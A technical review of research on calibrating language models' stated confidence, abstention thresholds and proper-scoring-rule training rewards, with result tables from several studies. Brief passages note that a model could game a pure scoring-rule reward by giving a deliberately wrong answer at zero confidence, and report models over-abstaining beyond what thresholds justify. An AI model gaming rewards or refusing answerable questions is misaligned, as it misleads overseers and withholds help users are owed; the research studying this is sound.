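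For their experiments, Kalai and colleagues used an equivalent version in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns $t$. Answering then has an expected score of $p$, so a model only has to compare $p$ with $t$. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another rescaling with the same cutoff and cautions that the rule gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that it estimates $p$ accurately. A model can therefore do badly because it misjudges $p$ or because it fails to apply $t$.

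A model that gets a share $a$ of its attempted answers right scores an average of $(a-t)/(1-t)$ per attempt. A negative total at $t=0.75$ therefore means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, and the model would have scored better by abstaining every time.

### Tests of whether models obey

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With a penalty of one point per error, all four scored higher when the prompt stated the penalty: GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18, Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22, Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.07 to 0.14, and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.43 to 0.46. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. But at 0.75 and 0.9 all four had negative scores, so they answered too often for the size of the penalty.

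These models adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough. Overconfidence could explain this, as Kalai and colleagues suggest, and so could a failure to apply the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) separates the two by comparing each decision with the model's stated confidence. A model that states 60% confidence should abstain when an error costs 3 points, whether or not 60% is accurate. The models in that study kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty far outweighed the reward. Poor knowledge can't explain decisions that contradict a model's stated confidence, although that figure may not reflect its internal confidence.

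*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) is the most detailed test so far. It covers four families of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of training each. Moon varied the threshold separately from an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, adding the instruction raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the instruction and by 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires more abstention at a higher threshold.

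Near-constant abstention could still be obedience. If a model rated almost every answer below 50%, it should abstain at all three thresholds. One of Moon's models declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, and its answers to those questions, when it had to give them, were right only 32% of the time. This explanation fails for the prompts without the extra line. There, some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one, which no fixed belief can justify. Such reversals affected 13.5% of questions on average and 40% for the worst model. (The stated threshold might itself have shifted a model's beliefs.)

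Moon then removed the need to estimate $p$. He showed each model its own earlier answer, the probability that it was correct, and the threshold, then asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.037. It rose to 0.18 when Moon posed the same problem without a question or an answer. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rate on real questions by only about 3 points. So a model that can partly apply the rule to a given probability may still not apply it to its own answers.

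Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect abstention more than the threshold it states. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to pick one of four options if they were more than a given percentage confident, and otherwise to abstain by asking for another model's advice. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. Their later results for Gemma therefore reflect a carefully chosen prompt, and a typical prompt may be much less effective. GPT-4o, by contrast, abstained too often. According to Moon, it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

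A developer can enforce a threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the probability it gave to "yes" into an estimated chance of being right. A program compared that estimate with the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The program scored clearly better than the "I abstain" prompt at 0.5, but the conversion did not always work on new material. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another about less familiar subjects, the program scored worse at 0.75 than it would have by abstaining on every question.

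Kalai and colleagues also found a benefit from an outside check, in which each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. With the one-point penalty stated, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Disagreement between the model's answers therefore contained information about its errors that it had not fully used when deciding whether to answer.

### Calibration when the prompt only asks

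Most prompts that ask a model for its confidence don't mention a scoring rule. Researchers have studied confidence stated in words since at least 2022, when Lin, Hilton and Evans published *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) then compared ways to ask models trained with human feedback for their confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested stated confidence with 200 private multiple-choice questions written for the purpose. They covered spatial reasoning, calculation, exact words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Fifteen models answered each question three times and gave a probability that their answer was right. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one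 minute per question.

The table shows selected results. The last column, calculated for this report as accuracy × (1 − accuracy), is the Brier score each model would get if it gave its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
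| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

The best models stated useful probabilities without being told of any reward. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on the Brier score, but Gemini's score came more from accuracy and Claude's more from giving lower confidence to answers that were wrong. Varying the stated confidence improved the volunteer's score even more. It did not improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, and Flash-Lite would have scored far better by stating 55% every time.

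As ffrench-Constant and colleagues note, five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. This benchmark is a little misleading, because a random guesser faces less uncertainty about being right than a model that is right two-thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 is among the five with a score of 0.191, but it would have scored worse, at 0.220, if it had always stated its accuracy as its confidence. The prompt may also have affected the results, because it described 25 as guessing among the four options, and on the unknowable questions models tended to write 25% even when they were right more often than that.

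Telling a model to be calibrated does not guarantee that it will be. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all about events after the models' training data ended. The prompt told the models to be calibrated and explained what this meant. The reported ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and only Claude had a better Brier score than a forecaster who always gave the base rate of 40%.

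The worst of these figures probably reflect a misunderstanding of the prompt, which asked for a yes-or-no prediction and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 50% only once. If its numbers referred to "yes", the predictions they imply would have been right about 41% of the time, but its actual predictions were right 65% of the time. It must often have predicted "no" and then given its confidence in "no". The same check suggests that the other models, except Claude, sometimes did this too. GPT-5.2's average confidence in its predictions was about 80%, so it was overconfident by about 15 points, much less than an ECE of 0.395 suggests. Claude was overconfident by about 5 points.

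Public results for newer models mostly concern when they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes a knowledge test that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, but not refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on it, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Such a test can show whether a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but not whether the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

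## Training models to rate their own answers

A developer can also use a scoring rule as a training reward instead of stating it in the prompt. The model answers a question and states its confidence, a program checks the answer against a known solution, and the rule computes a reward from the confidence and the result. Suppose a model writes "90%" after answers that are right 60% of the time. Under the Brier score, its average reward is −0.33, but it would be −0.24 if the model wrote "60%", so training on thousands of questions should move the model toward the lower number.

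A reply contains reasoning, an answer and a confidence, and training with a reward for the whole reply changes all three. If the reward is only a scoring rule, a model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Developers avoid this either by training only the confidence or by adding a reward for correct answers.

### Training only the confidence

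In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) have the model write its answer first, then give its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They treat the answer as fixed, so the reward changes only how the model chooses this number. The reward is the log score, under which a single wrong answer with a confidence of 10 would lose infinitely many points. To prevent this, the researchers clip the confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999, which makes the worst possible score about −6.9. They then rescale the rewards to run from −1 to 1.

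Even after clipping, the log score heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. A model improves its expected score by writing 10 instead of 9 only if its chance of being right is above 97.8%. Under the Brier score, the cutoff would be 95%.

The main experiment tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on trivia questions. Training lowered the ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, as expected when training doesn't change the answers. A probe, a small separate network that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right, did about as well on ECE (0.019) and slightly worse on AUROC (0.82). Bani-Harouni and colleagues conclude that the model already had information about its own errors and that training taught it to express this information in writing.

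They repeated the experiment with four other models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. In every case the ECE fell to between 0.03 and 0.15, though the probe's ECE was lower each time. The gains carried over unevenly to new subjects. On medical exam questions, the ECE of the model trained on trivia fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On commonsense questions it stayed at about 0.29, although the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

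Reinforcement learning is a roundabout way to train a confidence. The model tries one number, sees one reward, and has to learn from many such trials. But once a program has graded the answer, the developer can compute what every possible number would have scored. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, make use of this. Before a model writes a percentage, it assigns a probability to each candidate from 0 to 100. If $w_i$ is the probability of writing $i$%, and $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training loss is

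$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(a-\tfrac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

This is the average Brier score over everything the model might have written. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected loss is

$$p(1-p)+\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(\tfrac{i}{100}-p\right)^2,$$

which is smallest when the model puts all its weight on the percentage closest to $p$. A model that is right two times in three should learn to write 67%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes the same point about choices among listed options: when the right option is known, applying the scoring rule directly reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning, without the noise from sampling.

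The method needs little data or compute. Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. The results varied widely between models.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE before | HotpotQA ECE after | Average ECE on four other sets before | Average ECE on four other sets after |
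|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

All three models were trained with the same proper loss, yet Qwen remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it was trained on. The theorem identifies the best report but does not guarantee that a given training run will produce it. Li and colleagues caution that data, architecture and the course of training also matter.

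They also trained a Llama model to rate answers written by GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers. The Llama model had no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so a model can give well-calibrated ratings by judging the question and the answer, without self-knowledge.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

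Damani and colleagues train both parts of the reply at once. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the Brier score from the correctness reward:

$$R = a-(q-a)^2.$$

A right answer given with confidence $q$ scores $1-(1-q)^2$, and a wrong one scores $-q^2$. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 50%, the scores are 0.75 and −0.25. Damani and colleagues prove that a deliberately wrong answer never scores higher on average than an honest attempt.

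Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same formula from the exam rule of Kalai and colleagues, under which a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. They first stated a random threshold and the matching penalty for errors in each training prompt, and rewarded the model by that rule. This failed in much the same way as stating thresholds in prompts does without training. The model's refusal rate barely changed with the stated threshold, and it declined too many questions even when errors carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues blame a noisy training signal. The size of the penalties may have contributed, since a mistake at a threshold of 0.99 loses 99 points.

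Their second approach takes the threshold out of the prompt. The model always answers and states a confidence $q$, and a program shows the answer if $q$ is at least $t$ and withholds it otherwise. A right answer that the program shows earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a withheld answer earns $2t-1$, which leaves the best cutoff at $t$. Because nobody knows which threshold a user will want, the reward averages over all of them, as in the earlier derivation of the Brier score from the exam:

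$$\text{right: }\int_0^q 1\,dt+\int_q^1(2t-1)\,dt = q+(q-q^2)=1-(1-q)^2$$

$$\text{wrong: }\int_0^q (-1)\,dt+\int_q^1(2t-1)\,dt = -q+(q-q^2)=-q^2$$

These are the two RLCR rewards. For example, at 70% confidence, a right answer gets 0.7 from the thresholds at which the program shows it and 0.21 from the others, for a total of 0.91, or $1-0.3^2$.

The average can also give some thresholds more weight than others. When Wu and colleagues put most of the weight near 0 and 1, the resulting reward resembled the log score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) study the choice of weights in general in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Equal weighting penalizes being 20 points too confident as much as being 20 points too cautious. Other weightings penalize one of these errors less, although the honest report remains the best one. In the paper's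 experiments, models tended to err in the direction that was penalized less. A developer can therefore influence whether a model's remaining miscalibration leans toward overconfidence or excess caution.

### RLCR on questions with missing evidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest, so low confidence was often justified. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Training compared 32 replies to each question.

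The main test used 1,000 ordinary HotpotQA questions with both key paragraphs present. Six other sets on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense tested whether the calibration carried over. One comparison method trained a second model of the same size to judge the correctness-only model's answers.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA Brier score | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | Brier score on other sets | ECE on other sets |
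|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, prompted to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Correctness reward, judged by a second model | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
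| RLCR, told to skip the analysis | 61.7% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

RLCR cut the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The low ECE is more impressive because the test questions were easier than the training questions, so a model that had learned only to state its average training accuracy would have been underconfident. Still, varying the confidence from question to question improved the Brier score only a little. RLCR scored 0.21, while a model with 62.1% accuracy that always stated 62.1% confidence would score 0.235.

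Most of RLCR's improvement came from its reward, and a smaller part came from having the model analyse its uncertainty. The correctness-only model had not been trained to state a confidence, and the researchers obtained one by adding a sentence to the end of its reply. RLCR's prompt asked for more thought, which could also have explained its better result. The researchers separated the two effects with an ablation, removing parts of the method one at a time. When they gave the correctness-only model the full RLCR prompt, including the request to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE was still 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was 0.09 and its replies were less than half as long.

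On the unfamiliar sets, RLCR's average ECE was 0.21, about half that of the original model and less than half that of the correctness-only model. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that this is still a large error. The second model's judgments, which nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA, separated right from wrong answers less well on these sets, with an AUROC of 0.58 against RLCR's 0.68. Results also varied between the sets. On the commonsense questions, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the correctness-only model, whose confidence was 85 to 100% on every set, happened to look well calibrated.

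The gains on mathematics were smaller. After training on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, RLCR had an accuracy of 72.7% and an ECE of 0.10 on three sets of math problems, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the correctness reward. The second model matched RLCR's ECE and had a better AUROC, 0.78 compared with 0.67. RLCR reached a similar AUROC when the researchers first showed the model 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. This version had an ECE of 0.08, but its accuracy on questions outside mathematics was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR, because it often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

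RLCR also improved calibration in two other models trained on the HotpotQA data. The ECE on ordinary HotpotQA fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo 2 7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B, and each model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. When the RLCR model answered a question several times, a vote weighted by stated confidence picked the right answer more often than a simple majority vote, even though the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

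### Averaging over thresholds on hard mathematics

Wu and colleagues used mathematics problems to train Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, with their version of the reward. They report a smoothed form of ECE that does not depend on how claims are grouped. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the smoothed ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.22 for the correctness reward, and accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 70.5%. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems, the smoothed ECE was 0.18, compared with 0.56, and the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.90. GPT-5, which received no such training, solved 68% of the BeyondAIME problems, compared with 40% for the small model, but its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71.

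Wu and colleagues also claim that the skill transfers to factual questions. On SimpleQA, training on mathematics reduced the small model's smoothed ECE from 0.82 to 0.46, close to the 0.45 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and its Brier score was 0.34. It would have scored about 0.05 by stating 6% confidence every time. The training made it much less overconfident about facts, but it remained far from calibrated.

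The experiments included a method that needs no stated confidence. PPO, the training algorithm used in most of them, relies on a second network, the critic, to predict the reward of each reply. When the reward is for correctness, the critic's prediction estimates the chance that the reply is right, and the critic is trained to minimize squared error. The critic had a smoothed ECE of 0.06 on BeyondAIME, the best of any method, but 0.67 on SimpleQA, worse than that of the stated confidence.

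With only one confidence score for a long solution, a reader can't tell which step to check. Wu and colleagues therefore trained some models to rate every step, although the researchers could grade only the final answer. One version multiplied the step confidences to get a confidence for the whole solution. A model trained this way can stay overconfident about each step of a wrong solution, because ten steps at 80% multiply to a suitably low 11%. Another version used the lowest step confidence, so the model must mark at least one step as doubtful to give the whole solution a low confidence. With GPT-5 grading the individual steps, the smoothed ECE was 0.26 for the minimum, 0.31 for the product and 0.46 before training.

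### Whether calibration costs accuracy

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that training an overconfident model for accuracy conflicts with training it for calibration. Suppose such a model answers a question sometimes with 95% confidence and sometimes with 75%, and the more confident answers are right more often. Training for accuracy makes the more confident answers more common, which raises the average confidence. Training to reduce the average confidence makes the less confident answers more common, which lowers accuracy.

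This conflict arises in individual training steps, so it doesn't contradict the proof that RLCR's reward is highest for the best available answer with an honest confidence. Two simplifications also weaken the derivation of the conflict. It treats the accuracy that the confidence should match as fixed, although accuracy also rises as bold answers become more common. It also compares averages, while RLCR scores each reply separately. At 95% confidence, a right answer has a Brier score of 0.0025 and a wrong one about 0.90, so the Brier term adds to the incentive to answer correctly.

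The opposite happens at low confidence. Under RLCR, a right answer with confidence $q$ earns $2q$ more than a wrong answer with the same confidence. At 10% this is 0.2 points, compared with 1 point under a correctness reward, so a rare success on a hard problem may teach the model less. (Many training methods rescale the rewards for each question, which would offset part of this effect.)

Ma and colleagues did find a loss of accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on five sets of problems. Average accuracy was 60.4% with the correctness reward and 56.5% with RLCR. However, the correctness-only model's accuracy was only 57.4% when it had to state a confidence, so most of the difference may come from the request for a number. The largest drop, from 40.0% to 32.8%, was on the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and amounts to about two problems. On one programming test, accuracy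 was 32.0% with the correctness reward and 26.7% with RLCR; on another, it was 27.8% and 24.8%.

Ma and colleagues propose rewarding the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence only for calibration. This kept accuracy at 60.8% on the mathematics problems, with an ECE of 0.128 compared with RLCR's 0.139. When they merged the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258.

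Damani and colleagues had tried a similar separation with a less favourable result. They took the model trained only for correctness and used a Brier reward to train just its analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, it was as accurate as RLCR, but its ECE was 0.08 compared with RLCR's 0.03, and its AUROC was 0.53 compared with 0.69. They suspect that a model already trained for correctness is a poor starting point, and that learning both skills together helps. Ma and colleagues also trained both skills together, but with separate rewards, so the two results are compatible.

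Tan and colleagues point out that the calibration reward of Ma and colleagues is not a proper scoring rule. It penalizes the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target, which combines whether the reply was right with the share of right answers among all eight replies to the question. Suppose both parts count equally and the model gets a question right 70% of the time. The target is then about 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones minimizes the average gap by always reporting the more common target, 85%. Training in these experiments therefore produced good ECE without the theoretical guarantee that a proper scoring rule provides.

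### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for two confidence scores, one for its reasoning and one for its answer. They add a penalty to RLCR's reward. When the answer is right, the penalty grows with the squared gap between the two scores. When the answer is wrong, it grows with the square of the reasoning score. The penalty is meant to stop a model from being sure of an answer when it doubts the reasoning behind it.

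Because of the penalty, the reward is no longer strictly proper. With the weights Lee and Lee use, a model with a 70% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of about 67%. This distortion is small and discourages overconfidence.

Their study also tests other researchers' earlier methods by retraining them on the same mathematics data. In each cell below, the first figure is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second for Qwen3-8B. The unfamiliar sets cover factual questions and reasoning outside mathematics.

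| Method | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | ECE on unfamiliar sets | AUROC on unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 56.9% / 66.6% | 0.40 / 0.32 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| Behavioural calibration | 54.8% / 66.0% | 0.23 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.31 | 0.51 / 0.60 |
| RLCR | 54.8% / 66.0% | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.54 / 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% / 66.1% | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.54 / 0.69 |

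All three calibration methods reduced the ECE substantially and lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points. RL-ARC did best overall. But on unfamiliar questions the older model's AUROC was 0.54, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Lee and Lee tested this model further by shuffling RL-ARC's confidences at random among the questions. The ECE on unfamiliar sets rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, and the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.27. Even the shuffled confidences had a slightly lower ECE than RLCR's real ones. Most of the improvement on unfamiliar questions therefore came from lower and more varied confidences overall, and little from matching them to the right questions.

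Lowering confidence across the board can also worsen calibration. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right almost 90% of the time after each kind of training. The correctness-only model's ECE was 0.10, while RLCR's was 0.24 and RL-ARC's was 0.25. Models trained on harder problems had apparently learned to report lower confidence on easy ones too.

### Use outside research

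According to *Narrow Decision Models*, TypeSafe trains its decision model Jev with what it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. The company has not published the details, so outsiders cannot check whether the reward is a proper score. An open reimplementation picks an option at random according to the model's stated probabilities. The reward is 1 if the option is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave it. For an option with a stated probability of 80%, the reward is therefore 0.2 when it is right and -0.8 when it is wrong. These rewards average zero if the option is right 80% of the time, so training does not tend to raise or lower a calibrated probability. On average, the updates follow half the gradient of the Brier score.

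Large developers have at least studied such rewards. Several of the researchers behind behaviourally calibrated training work at ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, though they trained an open model from Alibaba in their experiments. The largest model trained in any of the experiments above had 9 billion parameters. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect larger models to respond similarly but lacked the computing power to test this.

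## Training models to forecast events

A model that forecasts an election or a court ruling cannot influence the outcome, so it can improve its average score only by finding better evidence or stating a better probability. A model that rates its own answer has some control over the event it is scored on, because it also writes the answer. Some of the forecasting experiments also use much larger models, with more than 100 billion parameters.

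### Learning from events that have already resolved

Waiting months for each reward would make training slow, so researchers mostly use past events from after the model's original training data ended. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) pick a past date, show the model only news published by then, and ask for the probability of an event that resolved later. A second model reads the later news, but not the forecast, and decides whether the event happened. A scoring rule then turns the forecast and the outcome into a reward. Unlike some published forecasts, a training forecast cannot change the outcome, which is already settled.

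The method fails if later information leaks into the question. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, an earlier study by much of the same team, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) dated every test forecast after the last training outcome and used another model to flag news articles that revealed later events. They also limited the test to questions whose scheduled closing date had passed by the time they built the dataset. If a dataset built in June includes a resolved question such as "Will this happen by December?", the answer is probably yes. They showed the model each training question only once, because on a second pass it could have memorized the outcome.

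The 2025 study trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the Brier score as the reward. On 1,265 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the model's Brier score fell from 0.215 to 0.190 when the researchers combined seven forecasts per question. That was better than the 0.202 scored by OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, but much worse than the 0.151 scored by the market's own prices.

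*Future-as-Label* used the log score to train Qwen3-32B, an open Alibaba model, on 5,120 questions. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, to 0.179, and its ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.10. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, but without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211.

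Models can also be trained on unresolved events. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that stores each forecast with the reasoning behind it, waits for the outcome, then adds the reward and updates the model. Nobody knows the outcome when the model makes its forecast, so the answer cannot leak. Successive rounds of training improved the accuracy and calibration of three open models.

### Five proper rules compared

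In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues compared five strictly proper scoring rules as rewards and kept the rest of the training setup the same. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about the news and tested it on 965 others. One question was whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 2026, and the model was given only articles published by 15 January.

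Three of the rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), belong to a family that lets a designer choose how much weight each decision threshold gets. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while Beta(2,8) gives most of the weight to low thresholds and Beta(8,8) to those near 50%.

The table's second column compares the loss from a small misreport at a belief of 10% with the loss from one of the same size at 50%. That column and the last row are calculations from the formulas and the base rate.

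| Reward | Loss at 10% relative to 50% | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 2.8 | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 1 | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.5 | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 12 | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0008 | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
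| Always stating 28.5% | – | 0.204 | −0.598 | 0 | 0.5 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score by a statistically significant amount. Since 28.5% of the test events happened, always forecasting 28.5% would score 0.204. The untrained model beat this benchmark by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model beat it by 0.039, so training roughly doubled the model's advantage over the base rate. Without training, taking the median of five forecasts lowered the model's score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the improvement from the Brier reward.

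### Why the rules taught different forecasts

All five rules have the same best report, but they differ in how much they penalize a report that misses it. If $w(t)$ is the weight a rule gives to threshold $t$, a forecaster who believes $p$ and reports $q$ loses, on average,

$$\int_p^q (t-p)\,w(t)\,dt \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,w(p)\,(q-p)^2$$

compared with an honest report. This weight is the curvature of the convex curve of honest forecasters' expected scores. For the Brier score the weight is 2 everywhere. For the log score it is $1/(t(1-t))$, which is 11.1 at a threshold of 10% and 4 at 50%. For Beta(8,8) it is proportional to $t^7(1-t)^7$, so a small misreport near 10% loses about 1,300 times less than one near 50%.

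With unlimited data and a model that could learn the right probability for every question, these differences would disappear, because every rule would lead to the same forecasts. But this training consisted of 200 updates with 32 questions each, which did not cover the whole dataset, and each question provided eight forecasts but only one outcome. With so little data, a model mostly learns to avoid the errors that lose the most reward. Fewer than 30% of the events happened, so a good forecaster often had to choose between low probabilities such as 5% and 15%. Beta(8,8) offers almost no reward for choosing well between them, and misreporting in this range loses even less than the small amounts people overlook in experiments.

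This explanation fits the poor calibration of the Beta(8,8) model and the good calibration of the log and Beta(2,8) models. It doesn't fit every result. At a probability of 10%, the spherical reward penalizes errors less than the Brier reward does, but it produced a slightly lower ECE. Turtel and colleagues used the same learning rate and other settings for every rule, so Beta(8,8) might have done better with settings chosen for it.

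The main comparison used one training run per rule, which is too few to rank rules whose scores are so close. When Turtel and colleagues trained with the log and Brier rewards three times each, the log reward had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.165 compared with 0.166, and the AUROC was the same. The log reward was still better calibrated on average, with an ECE of 0.043 compared with 0.066, although its worst run had a higher ECE (0.063) than the Brier reward's best (0.059).

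They also used a statistical model to split the improvement in the Brier score into three parts: less systematic bias, more relevant information, and less random noise. Lower bias contributed the most with both the log and the Brier reward, at about 6% of the untrained model's score. The Brier reward added more information (3.7% compared with 1.3%), while the log reward removed more noise (2.6% compared with 0.4%). The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, so much of what they learned may have been that most of these events don't happen.

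A simple correction, fitted to the same training questions, might have removed much of that bias without retraining the model. Turtel and colleagues compared their models with the original model but not with a corrected version. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for this kind of comparison, with the same data, model and computing budget on both sides. Three of the Turtel study's five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the questions, so they have a commercial interest in the success of this kind of training.

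### How normalizing rewards undoes the incentive

A proper reward can still produce dishonest forecasts if the training algorithm changes it. The standard version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the average preserves the incentive to report honestly, but dividing by the standard deviation can reverse it.

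Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and half of the model's replies say 80% while the other half say 90%. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the 80% forecast receives −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it does not, while the 90% forecast receives −0.01 and −0.81. The table shows how training pushes the model toward or away from each reply.

| | Event happens (80%) | Event does not happen (20%) | Average push |
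|---|---|---|---|
| 80% reply, average subtracted | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.005 |
| 90% reply, average subtracted | +0.015 | −0.085 | −0.005 |
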